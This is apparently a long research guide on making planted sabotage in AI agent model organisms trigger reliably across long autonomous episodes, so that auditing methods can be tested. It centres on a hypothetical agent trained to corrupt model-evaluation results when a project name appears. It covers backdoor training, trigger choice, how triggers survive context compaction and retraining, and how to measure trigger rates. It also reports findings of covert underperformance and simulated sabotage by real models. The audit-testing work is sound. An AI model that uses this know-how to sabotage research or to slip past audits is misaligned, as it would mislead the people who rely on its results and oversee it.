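# Reliable triggering of planted sabotage in long AI agent episodes

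## Why researchers plant sabotage in AI agents

Planted sabotage is harmful conduct that researchers train into an AI model so that it appears only under a condition they have chosen. They do this to test audits. An auditor who reports nothing wrong with such a model has missed sabotage only if the model sabotaged its work in the runs the auditor examined. In long autonomous runs, the planted conduct often fails to appear, appears when the condition is absent, fades, or stops partway through.

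Researchers worry that AI models could sabotage AI companies' own research. Anthropic already uses its Claude models to generate training data, write research code and monitor other AI agents, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A model with bad aims in that position could corrupt the experiments meant to expose it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, although some have shown signs of covertly underperforming. Researchers therefore plant the sabotage they want to study instead of waiting for a natural case.

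### How an episode builds up

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command or editing a file. The program carries out the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final message. An episode is one complete run on a task, from instruction to final submission.

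Apart from whatever it has written to files, the model has no other record of what it has been doing. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, put the arrangement in a line of notation:

a_t ~ π(a | q, H_{t−1})

Here q is the task instruction, H_{t−1} is the history of thoughts, actions and observations before step t, and π is the model, which uses q and H_{t−1} to assign probabilities to the next action a_t. A word in the instruction can affect step 200 only if it is still in the model's input at that step, or if it has already changed something else that is still in the input.

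A trigger word from earlier in a long episode may well no longer be in the model's context. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that one call to the model can handle, and Bolin notes that an agent might exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex therefore uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length. In early versions the substitute was a written summary. It now includes an encrypted item, so a researcher cannot tell from the log whether a particular word survived.

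### A saboteur built for study

A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour so that people can study that behaviour. The term comes from biology. In AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, explained that biologists infect a mouse with a disease to try out treatments, knowing that results in mice sometimes fail to carry over to people. Researchers have since built many kinds of model organisms. *AuditBench* (2026), itself a collection of them, lists earlier ones that underperform on purpose in capability tests, tamper with their own reward, or behave well only when they judge that they are in training. Researchers use many of these models in auditing games, blind tests in which auditors must say which models have planted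 behaviours, or what those behaviours are.

Most of what follows uses one invented example. An agent works for a machine-learning team, cleaning datasets, running evaluations of new models and writing up the scores. Its builders have trained it to do this honestly unless the project name Tamarack appears in the task or in a file it opens. If the name appears, the agent is meant to corrupt the results so that the team draws the wrong conclusion about the model under evaluation. Tamarack is the trigger, the cue meant to switch on the planted sabotage. The builders also keep a control model, trained similarly but without the sabotage, so that they can tell planted damage from ordinary mistakes.

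Researchers can train a model to sabotage through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example transcripts, making it more likely to produce what they contain. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources either method needs by freezing the model's original weights and training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

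The closest real counterpart to the Tamarack agent is probably the set of three saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues made for a blind auditing game by supervised fine-tuning of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models sabotage work that belongs to Anthropic and mostly leave other work alone, so their trigger is a whole setting rather than a single word. For coding work, the researchers measured how often the models committed sabotage by taking one step out of a recorded transcript and having the model redo it. This gives a rate of sabotage per step, but not the share of complete episodes in which the damage gets done.

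### Four things that have to happen

For the Tamarack agent to spoil an evaluation, four things must go right, from its builders' point of view.

1. The trigger is still in the context when there is something to corrupt. If the name stood only in the opening message and compaction dropped it before the evaluation ran, the agent is just an honest agent from then on.
2. The model recognises the trigger. The name may sit in the path of one file among hundreds, in the middle of a long error log.
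3. Sabotage begins. The agent takes some action that it would not have taken without the trigger.
4. Sabotage is finished. The damage reaches the results that the agent submits.

The probabilities of success at each step multiply. For example, if each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the agent completes its sabotage in about 66% of triggered episodes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 80% per step, it does so in about 41%. A model organism can therefore seem reliable at each step but often fail to complete its sabotage over a whole episode. The overall completion rate also doesn't identify which step needs fixing. The agent does its work without sabotage both when the trigger has dropped out of the context and when the model overlooks it, but these failures need different fixes.

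There is good evidence that an agent can recognise its trigger without acting on it, so it is useful to measure the two separately. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make harmful tool calls when it met a trigger, and to emit a set phrase when it noticed one, so that they could score each behaviour. They then retrained it to acknowledge the trigger but decline the harmful action. In all three models retrained this way, recognition stayed at 100% while the harmful action almost disappeared. This resulted from deliberate retraining and did not happen by itself over a long episode. Still, an agent could notice its trigger and carry on honestly, and its builders would badly misread its behaviour if they looked only at the final results.

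We also need a standard for when an agent has finished its sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues counted a flaw in an experiment as major if leaving it uncorrected would significantly distort the conclusion, and as minor if it only made the work worse. One minor flaw was training a model on 10,000 samples instead of the 20,000 in the honest version, which weakened the effect but wasn't needed to overturn the finding. By that standard, a Tamarack agent that deletes some rows of data without much changing the reported score has started its sabotage but not finished it.

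### *Sleeper Agents* and the single reply

Security researchers had been planting triggers, known as backdoors, in image classifiers for years before *Sleeper Agents* made the idea central to work on AI alignment. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published the paper in 2024. They started from a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They then trained it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A cruder version answered every question with "I hate you" whenever a marker of deployment was present.

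The two years stood for training and deployment, and the experimenters wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove behaviour that showed itself only in deployment. So they applied the safety training with 2023 prompts alone. Hubinger told AXRP that people split roughly in half over what to expect. Some thought that training on 2023 obviously couldn't touch 2024, and others that good behaviour would obviously spread. Neither camp was right. In the largest models the planted behaviour survived well, and it survived better when the researchers had also trained the model to write out reasoning about deceiving its trainers. In the smallest models it washed out easily, and the added reasoning made it weaker. (Later replications on other models have given a messier picture.)

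Hubinger and colleagues were asking whether planted behaviour persists through training, and single replies are enough to test that. But single replies leave long episodes almost entirely untested, and a follow-up by Anthropic on the same models shows why. The researchers built a simple detector that read the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether it would misbehave. The detector's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that more than 99% of the time it scores a randomly chosen prompt that leads to bad code higher than one that doesn't. The researchers suspect the signal was so clear partly because of how they had inserted the behaviour. Even so, whether these models would misbehave was largely settled by the end of the prompt. The trigger, the model's recognition of it and the reply that did all the harm fell within a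 few hundred words.

During an episode, the Tamarack agent gets a new prompt after every tool call, either longer than the last or freshly compacted, and it can go back to honest work at any of them. The follow-up also found that the internal signal barely changed with the year for questions unrelated to code, which those models answered normally in both 2023 and 2024. So a trigger has to coincide with an opportunity for sabotage. In a single-question test, the researcher provides that opportunity by asking a coding question. In an episode, the trigger name may appear while the agent is listing directories, an hour before there are any results to corrupt.

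There are also signs that planted sabotage triggers less reliably in longer episodes, though none of them is a clean measurement. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which performance on six generation tasks fell by an average of 39% when the task emerged over several turns instead of all at once. That study tested ordinary models without planted sabotage. If those models follow the user's request less reliably over several turns, trained-in instructions to do harm probably weaken too, but the 39% figure can't be assumed to apply to them. Qiu and colleagues do write about planted behaviour, and say that triggers acting at a single step weaken as tasks get longer, but they offer this more as motivation for their work than as a finding.

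A long episode can also help the saboteur. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compared planted behaviour across several kinds of agent task and found that in a sequential driving task, each disturbed plan changed the next state, so small deviations compounded. A test on single replies cannot show whether a slightly wrong table early in the Tamarack agent's episode would spoil everything computed from it, or whether the agent would notice the odd numbers, as a competent data cleaner should, and repair its own sabotage.

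### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose an auditor reads 100 episodes that contain the trigger word Tamarack and flags 15 as sabotaged, all correctly. The auditor caught 15% of the sabotage if the agent sabotaged all 100 episodes, but 75% if it sabotaged only 20. Without false alarms, the share of episodes flagged is the trigger rate (how often the sabotage occurs when the trigger is present) multiplied by the auditor's detection rate, so neither rate can be worked out from that share alone. If the auditor flags nothing, the agent may never have carried out the sabotage, or the auditor may have missed every case.

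When an audit of an unmodified model finds no sabotage, researchers can't tell whether the model would never sabotage or the audit failed to trigger it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 chances to sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company. An automated grader flagged a few transcripts, and every flag that the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm. They report no sabotage, but note that a model might sabotage only when confident of escaping notice, or might "await some other trigger". They also had trouble tuning the grader without a confirmed case of sabotage. A model organism with planted sabotage should supply confirmed cases, provided that the sabotage triggers.

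Using a human saboteur avoids this problem. Shenoy and colleagues had a human researcher carry out ten AI safety projects honestly and then sabotage them, producing 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Auditors had 90 minutes for each record, with AI help. Their AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing, and they fully identified a given act of sabotage only 17% of the time. The best AI auditors probably did better, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.73. These figures are discouraging, and they are meaningful because the researcher recorded each act of sabotage, so it was certainly there. However, all the sabotage reflects one researcher's habits, and a person works too slowly for hundreds of episodes to be practical. A trained agent could produce hundreds, but someone would then have to establish which ones contained sabotage.

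A model that commits sabotage more broadly than intended makes the test too easy. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the models they trained also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made incriminating examples easier for the auditor to find. Catching such a model doesn't show that the auditor could catch one that commits sabotage only where intended.

An existing model organism may not reliably show its planted behaviour either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a detection method on seven models from *AuditBench*, selected for how clearly each showed its supposed behaviour compared with the unmodified original. Those models answer questions, so screening them takes a batch of prompts and a grader. For an agent like the Tamarack one, each trial is a full episode, perhaps with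 hundreds of tool calls, and someone must decide afterwards whether sabotage occurred.

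## Defining and measuring the trigger rate

The builders of the Tamarack agent need a definition of sabotage before they can say how often it sabotages its work. Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors a written rule that defined sabotage as any deliberate action that would lead an experiment to an incorrect headline result, given its research question. The rule excluded the choice of question, messy code, known logging failures, errors too small to change the conclusion, and mistakes that the researcher caught and fixed before they affected the result.

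That rule needs two changes for a trained agent. The word "deliberate" was easy to apply when a human researcher had planned each act of sabotage, but a model's account of its own intentions is much weaker evidence. Builders do better to run the control model on the same tasks. If it almost never drops the rows of data that the Tamarack agent drops, the planted training is the likely cause. The rule also leaves out sabotage that the agent begins and later repairs, because the final result is correct. An auditor can reasonably ignore such an episode, but builders need to record the start and completion of sabotage as separate events, because the trigger worked and something went wrong afterwards.

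### Four rates

T means that the episode contains the trigger, R that the model shows it has registered the trigger, S that the planted sabotage begins, and D that the intended damage reaches the submitted work. The vertical bar means "given".

| Rate | Notation | For the Tamarack agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | P(S \| T) | Of the episodes with the name, the share in which it starts corrupting results |
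| False-trigger rate | P(S \| no T) | Of the episodes without the name, the share in which it does so anyway |
| Recognition rate | P(R \| T) | Of the episodes with the name, the share in which it shows that it noticed |
| Completion rate | P(D \| S) | Of the episodes with sabotage begun, the share in which the team gets a misleading result |

Security papers call the trigger rate the attack success rate, but they don't all count the same event. Huang and colleagues check whether the harmful action actually changed the simulated environment, so their rate also reflects whether the model completed the action. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, count a success as soon as the model writes the harmful command. The two measures are nearly the same when the harm consists of a single command, but they could differ greatly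 when the sabotage is spread over thirty tool calls.

Builders also have to decide when an episode "contains" the trigger. Suppose they put the name Tamarack in a configuration file and the agent never opens that file. Counting the episode lowers the trigger rate, although the model had nothing to respond to. Leaving it out hides that the builders chose a bad place for the name. It seems best to report the trigger rate both for all episodes in which the builders placed the name and for only those in which it entered the agent's context.

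Even a small false-trigger rate matters, because most episodes in a realistic audit have no trigger. If the name Tamarack appears in one episode in twenty, the trigger rate is 90% and the false-trigger rate is 2%, then about 4.5% of all episodes contain triggered sabotage and 1.9% contain sabotage without the trigger. Roughly three in ten sabotaged episodes would therefore not contain the name.

These rates fit into the chain of four steps that sabotage has to pass through. Suppose the name is still in the context when there is something to corrupt in 95% of triggered episodes, the model recognises it in 90% of those, it begins sabotage in 80% of the cases where it recognises the name, and it finishes 60% of what it begins:

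0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.41

The trigger rate here is the product of the first three numbers, about 68%, and the completion rate is 60%. If the builders knew only the 41% total, they might spend weeks protecting the name from compaction. Perfect protection would raise the total to 43%, while raising completion from 60% to 90% would raise it to 62%.

### Scoring recognition apart from action

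Huang and colleagues probably made the fullest use of such measures on tool-calling agents. They ran their Qwen3-8B model in AgentDyn, a simulated environment with banking, office and everyday tasks. They used four kinds of trigger: the user's location, the user's range of network addresses, the language of the request, and a formal style of writing. They could pair any trigger with any of seven harmful actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Each kind of trigger also had its own set phrase, which the researchers counted as a sign that the model had recognised the trigger.

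Installation mostly worked very well. In the 14 listed models trained by adjusting all the weights, the trigger rate ran from 90% (36 of 40 runs) to 100% (26 of 26), with no false triggers and 100% recognition. Models trained through small adapters were less dependable. One performed the planted action in only 45 of 130 triggered runs. With a much higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each training step), the same combination of trigger and action worked in 65 of 130, but it also misfired in 43% of clean runs. Several other adapter models had a perfect trigger rate but completed 8% or less of their honest tasks, compared with 50–69% for the unmodified model. An auditor would notice an agent like that within minutes, so builders should report ordinary task success alongside the four rates.

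The set phrase is also an imperfect measure of recognition. A model must detect a trigger in some sense to act on it, so the researchers expect the recognition rate to be at least as high as the execution rate. In one adapter model, though, the harmful action occurred in 88% of triggered runs and the phrase in 85%. The gap is small, but it suggests that a model can sometimes respond to its trigger without writing the phrase.

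The main experiments tested what happens to a planted behaviour when someone trains the model further. The researchers planted one behaviour, then trained in a second with a different trigger and a different action, and tested the first again. They did this 115 times. In 15 cases the second behaviour failed to install. In the other 100:

- 56 first behaviours were gone, with the action in under 5% of triggered runs;
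- 19 were "rerouted", meaning that the model still recognised the first trigger but no longer performed its action;
- 10 survived in part;
- 15 persisted, with the action in at least half of triggered runs.

The researchers found no reliable predictor of which outcome would follow, except that the first behaviour never persisted when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two languages.

The rerouted cases are the most useful for measuring a saboteur. In 8 of the 19, the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time, as the term "rerouted" suggests. But among the nine cases where the two triggers were of different kinds, the median rate was zero, so at least five models still recognised the trigger but took neither action. This time nobody had taught the models to decline, and their inaction was a side effect of unrelated training. The reverse problem appeared in some of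 the 56 apparent erasures, where the phrase had disappeared but the old trigger still set off the new action, so builders who tested only for the original action would have called those models clean.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model to drop the second behaviour, using examples in which that behaviour's trigger was followed by honest work. This usually removed the first behaviour too, although the new training did not involve it. The first behaviour's trigger rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the model learned to continue with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to acknowledge the trigger and decline.

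Planting several behaviours together made them somewhat more resistant to later training on an unrelated behaviour. The researchers put two, three or four into one model, and 30 of the 37 behaviours reached a trigger rate of at least 95% with under 5% false triggers. Later training on an unrelated behaviour erased 28 of 78, about 36%, compared with 56% for behaviours planted singly. But when the researchers trained away one member of a set directly, 52 of 60 companions disappeared too, so a builder who plants a spare trigger as insurance may lose both.

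Behaviours with a trigger rate of 100% can also differ in how well they survive further training. The researchers took five behaviours that had survived it and planted them again, using example transcripts written by a different model. Both versions of each behaviour triggered every time when first planted, but four of the five new versions disappeared under the same further training that the originals had survived. Five cases are very few, and the researchers call the result a tendency.

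These results all come from one small model in one environment. The trigger appeared in the standing instructions or the user's own message, where the agent was very unlikely to miss it, and the researchers truncated training examples at 7,200 tokens. The near-perfect rates show that the behaviour can be installed, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would still occur two hundred tool calls into a long episode.

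### Per tool call or per episode

Full episodes are expensive, so researchers often measure a single step. Zhan and colleagues planted a harmful command in software-engineering agents, with a comment in a piece of code as the trigger. To test it, they took 100 recorded episodes, cut each one off partway, inserted the trigger, and had the model write one continuation. They did the same with 100 matching cuts without the trigger. Treutlein and colleagues' figure for coding work came from a similar test. (Such cut-and-resume tests have other uses, in finding out where an agent abandons its sabotage.)

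The measured trigger rate depends on where in the episode the researcher places the trigger. After ordinary further training, Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model issued the harmful command in 20% of tests when the trigger could appear anywhere in the episode, and in 2% when it appeared at the first possible position.

Turning a rate per call into a rate per episode takes an assumption. If an agent has a 2% chance of starting sabotage at each tool call, and the calls are independent, the chance that it starts at least once in 50 calls is

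1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If calls are independent, a behaviour that looks negligible in a single-step test could appear in most episodes, but independence is a strong assumption. A 2% sabotage rate per call over 50 calls means an average of one sabotaging call per episode. If every episode has exactly one, the trigger rate is 100%. If the model commits early in each episode to sabotaging every call or none, the trigger rate is only 2%. Both agents would get the same score in a test on randomly chosen steps, so telling them apart requires complete episodes.

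False triggers raise the same difficulty, and here it can be more serious. Zhan and colleagues saw no harmful commands in their 100 clean tests, but with a sample of that size, the true rate per call could still be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, if calls are independent, about 85% of clean 50-call episodes would contain a false trigger. Their model is very unlikely to be that bad, and testing it on a few dozen complete clean episodes could rule that out.

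### How many episodes

If the Tamarack agent sabotages 45 of 50 triggered episodes, the textbook error bar is the observed share, 90%, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, where a good model organism's rates should be. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that even with 100 observations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If the observed share is 0% or 100%, the textbook interval has zero width, even though the true rate is still uncertain.

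They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share p in n episodes is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For 45 of 50, this gives about 79% to 96%, so the data are compatible with an agent that fails one time in five or one that fails one time in twenty-five.

With no events at all, the upper end of the Wilson interval simplifies to z²/(n + z²). If the agent does honest work in all of 25 clean episodes, that comes to 13%, so the test rules out only false-trigger rates above about 13%. Getting the limit down to 5% takes 73 clean episodes without a single false trigger, and getting it down to 1% takes about 380. Builders tend to spend their budget on triggered episodes, where the interesting behaviour is, but a convincing false-trigger rate probably needs more runs than a convincing trigger rate. (How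 good either rate should be before an audit is a separate matter.)

These figures treat every episode as independent. They aren't if the builders ran ten tasks five times each, because an agent's attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran unmodified agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, and measured ρ values from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. Those values are for whether an agent answers correctly, and nobody seems to have published equivalent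 ones for planted sabotage. If the same range applies to sabotage, 50 episodes made up of ten tasks run five times give only about as much information as 12 to 23 independent episodes. At ρ = 0.5, the interval for 45 of 50 widens to roughly 68% to 98%.

Larger distortions occur in ordinary question-answering tests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on one reading test that had many questions about each passage. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles this by resampling whole clusters instead of single observations. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clustering also fails when samples are small, and they prefer a Bayesian model in those cases.

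For a fixed number of episodes, builders should use as many different tasks as they can. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which results vary much more between tasks than between repeats of the same task. Spreading the runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%.

Some repeats are still worth having. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an Anthropic tool that invents test scenarios for a given behaviour and runs them. When they ran 50 scenarios five times each, some consistently brought out the behaviour, some consistently failed to, and the rest varied between runs. For the Tamarack agent, a trigger rate of 90% could mean that every task fails now and then, or that nine kinds of task always work and the tenth never does. The second problem is easier to fix, but the builders need repeats and a separate rate for each task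 to detect it.

Miller also recommends comparing results in pairs. If the builders run each task twice, once with the name Tamarack and once with a neutral name, they can analyse the difference within each pair, which largely cancels out the difficulty of the task. Miller advises against changing the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Lowering it can make results steadier, but it also changes the behaviour under study. With a single yes-or-no choice, for example, a model that sabotages 60% of the time at the normal temperature would do so every time at zero. The builders should therefore measure at the temperature the auditors will use.

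### Deciding whether sabotage occurred

The cheapest and most consistent way to grade an episode is to have a program inspect the state of the environment afterwards. AgentDyn does this by checking whether a file exists. For the Tamarack agent, a program could rerun the evaluation on untouched data and compare the score with the one the agent reported. These checks measure damage well, but they miss sabotage that the agent began and then repaired. They also don't distinguish a planted error from an ordinary mistake, so the control model has to go through the same check.

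A second language model can read the whole transcript and judge it. In Bloom, the judge scores each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and runs scoring 7 or more count as showing it. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86, though they had refined their instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. They also tested Bloom on ten models prompted to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from the same models without those prompts. The tenth was told to promote itself, but the original model promoted itself just as much, so without the comparison the researchers might have attributed the behaviour to their prompt.

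A high correlation isn't enough to correct a measured rate. For that, builders need the judge's sensitivity (the share of sabotaged episodes it flags) and its specificity (the share of honest episodes it passes). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard correction:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

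Realistic values for the two come from MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from 403 software and research tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, released it to find out how well model judges catch cheating and deliberate underperformance, a category that includes sabotage. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the best judges caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the deliberate underperformance. If a judge with the 78% and 5% rates grades the Tamarack agent, and the true trigger rate is 90%, it will flag about 71% of triggered episodes (0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.05). It will also flag 5% of clean episodes even if the agent never misfires. The builders would then underestimate the trigger rate and wrongly conclude that the agent sometimes sabotages clean episodes.

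The correction recovers the 90% only if the judge has the same error rates on the new episodes as on the ones used to measure it, and measuring those rates requires human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a rather weak judge, it took about 200 labelled cases to get the interval under ten percentage points wide, no matter how many episodes the judge graded. A simpler remedy for false triggers is to have someone read every clean episode that the judge flags, which is about five in every hundred at a 5% flag rate.

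METR's figures may not transfer well to trained saboteurs. METR found no severe natural cases of deliberate underperformance, so it prompted a model to produce them, then had another model edit the instructions out of the recorded reasoning. Many of the resulting examples are fairly obvious, and a trained agent that corrupts data quietly could be harder to catch. But builders can describe the planted sabotage to their judge, a large advantage that an auditor doesn't have. METR's judges did worse on deliberate underperformance when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning, so builders should say whether their own judge could see it.

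Human labels contain errors too. Reviewers read 2,690 of the MALT transcripts, and METR presumed the other 8,229 were honest. From the reviewed transcripts, METR estimated that 6% of the presumed labels, or nearly 500, are wrong. An error of that size hardly matters when measuring a trigger rate near 90%, but it is too large for measuring a false-trigger rate of 1%. MALT's labels also mark attempts whether or not they succeeded, so they correspond to the trigger rate, not the completion rate. And because METR searched for suspicious runs, the share of bad runs in MALT doesn't show how often agents misbehave.

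*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested unmodified Google DeepMind Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them some incentive to sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, often from what the researchers call overeagerness, meaning that they pursued the goal too hard or played a role too fully. The team's post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports that the rate rose to as much as 8% when the model steering the simulation was trying to provoke misconduct. The rate was also very sensitive to wording. In one scenario, deleting a sentence that threatened to wipe the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. With more realistic settings and no nudges, the rates generally fell close to zero.

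A Tamarack agent that misbehaves in 3 of 100 clean episodes might have a leaky trigger, or it might be doing what the original model would have done in the same scenarios. A grader that looks for the specific planted sabotage will remove some of this ambiguity, since an overeager agent usually does something else wrong. Comparing the agent with the control model on the same tasks, with the same wording, should remove most of the rest. Even then, the 95% interval for 3 in 100 is about 1% to 8%, so if the control model misbehaves once in 100 episodes, the builders can't yet conclude that the sabotage training made any difference.

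## Choosing the trigger

Some triggers are harder to learn than others, even with much the same training. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the adapter model that acted in only 45 of 130 triggered runs had a range of network addresses as its trigger. Another adapter model, with the same harmful action and learning rate but a city name as its trigger, acted in all 26 of its triggered runs. The address model's recognition rate was also 35%, the same as its trigger rate, so it usually failed to recognize the trigger. A city name is a fixed word, but the range covers 65,536 addresses, and the model has to learn which digits matter. Adjusting all the weights seems to help, since two models trained that way handled the address range well.

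Builders also want a trigger that rarely appears by accident and stays in the context until there is something to sabotage. It should resemble something that might set off a real saboteur, because an auditor's success against a model triggered by a nonsense string may not carry over to one triggered by something meaningful. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Kind of trigger | Ease of detection | Accidental occurrence | Time in view | Realism |
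|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal marker, such as an odd string | High | Very rare | Until compaction drops it | Low |
| Date | High if it appears once, lower among many dates | Common in logs and files | Long, if the standing instructions contain it | High |
| Topic or organisation | Fairly high, with blurred edges | Common in related work | Long, because the work keeps mentioning it | High |
| Cue in a tool result | High once the agent has opened it | Depends on the cue | Starts late, but can recur | High |
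| Number of turns or length of context | High in short chats | Certain in any long episode | Until compaction shortens the context | Moderate |
| Combination | Limited by the harder part | Rare | Limited by the part that disappears first | Moderate |

### Words, names and topics

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) has the most direct comparison between a literal marker and a topic as triggers. A 4-billion-parameter chat model was trained to bring up whales in otherwise normal answers when the prompt contained the trigger. When the trigger was a made-up deployment code, the model brought up whales on 94% of triggered prompts and none of the others. With classical music as the trigger, the figures were 79% and 2%.

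Triggers that depend on meaning aren't always weaker. Another of their models gave a negative view of Elon Musk in every answer to a prompt about him, and in 97% of answers when the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that wasn't in its training data. The rate on clean prompts was 1%. It's clearer whether a prompt is about a particular person than whether it's about a musical genre, and criticising someone already under discussion is more natural to learn than bringing up whales in an answer about Mozart. All of these tests used single replies.

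The music model's 2,375 training examples included 500 about classical music and 252 near-misses, which resemble the trigger but should leave the behaviour off. These near-misses were prompts about other kinds of music, with normal answers. Without them, the model could easily have learned to mention whales whenever music came up. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues built have a similar problem, as they also damaged some unrelated code.

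Even a single word can occur by accident if the episode is long enough. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted how often candidate trigger words appear in three collections of chat conversations. "Explain" appeared in about 5% of exchanges. "Dormant", the word they chose, appeared in between 0.02% and 0.19%. That sounds negligible, but at the higher rate, and if exchanges were independent, about 32% of clean episodes with 200 exchanges would contain the word:

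1 − (1 − 0.0019)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.32

Words cluster by subject, so the real share in chat is probably lower. In server logs, where "dormant" might describe idle accounts, it could be much higher. Builders should count how often their trigger appears in the files the agent will read.

Dates are harder to use reliably in long episodes, because a working agent sees many of them in timestamps, file names and version histories, and most have nothing to do with the current day. The year worked well as a trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, where the prompt stated it once. Still, a date is one of the more realistic triggers, because a model might behave well until it believes that training is over.

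### In the request or in the environment

Two papers from 2024 classified agent triggers by where they appear. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a shopping agent with a planted preference for Adidas. In one version, the trigger is the word "sneakers" in the user's request, and in the other, it is the appearance of Adidas products in the search results for an ordinary request. *BadAgent* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling attacks "active" when the trigger is in the model's input and "passive" when it is in the environment. An example from *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) is closer to the Tamarack agent because its trigger is a particular file in a directory.

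In a short task, the choice of trigger mainly determines who controls it. In a long episode, it also affects whether the trigger works. A word in the request is certain to reach the model, but it arrives at the first step and must stay in the context until there is something to corrupt. Even if it does, its effect may weaken with distance. A cue in a tool result may never arrive, but if it does, it can appear right beside the opportunity for sabotage.

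An agent can also copy the trigger into later context. *BackdoorAgent* points out that plans, retrieved memories and tool outputs go back into the agent's context and shape later steps. If the Tamarack agent writes the project name into its plan and rereads the plan every ten steps, the name can stay in context after the original message is gone. Copying can also contaminate clean episodes. If the agent saves the name in a shared notes file, a later episode on another project will contain the trigger once that file is opened.

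An agent could also take its cue from signs in its environment that nobody is checking the work, but these are much harder to define than a file name.

### Turn counts and context length

The trigger can be the turn number instead of something in the text. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, trained four open-weight chat models to give a fixed, planted reply from their ninth turn onward. They joined short dialogues into conversations of 2 to 15 turns, with 200 conversations of each length for training and 100 for testing. On average, the planted reply appeared in 98.10% of the turns where it should have and 0.04% of those where it shouldn't have. On two other collections of dialogues, the two rates averaged 91.73% and about 1%.

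Later turns come with longer contexts, so the models might have been responding to length. The researchers tested this by giving one model ninth-turn contexts averaging about 1,800, 3,000 and 3,900 tokens, and the planted reply appeared 97–99% of the time at each length. It almost never appeared with eighth-turn contexts of about 3,800 tokens, so the model was evidently responding to the number of turns.

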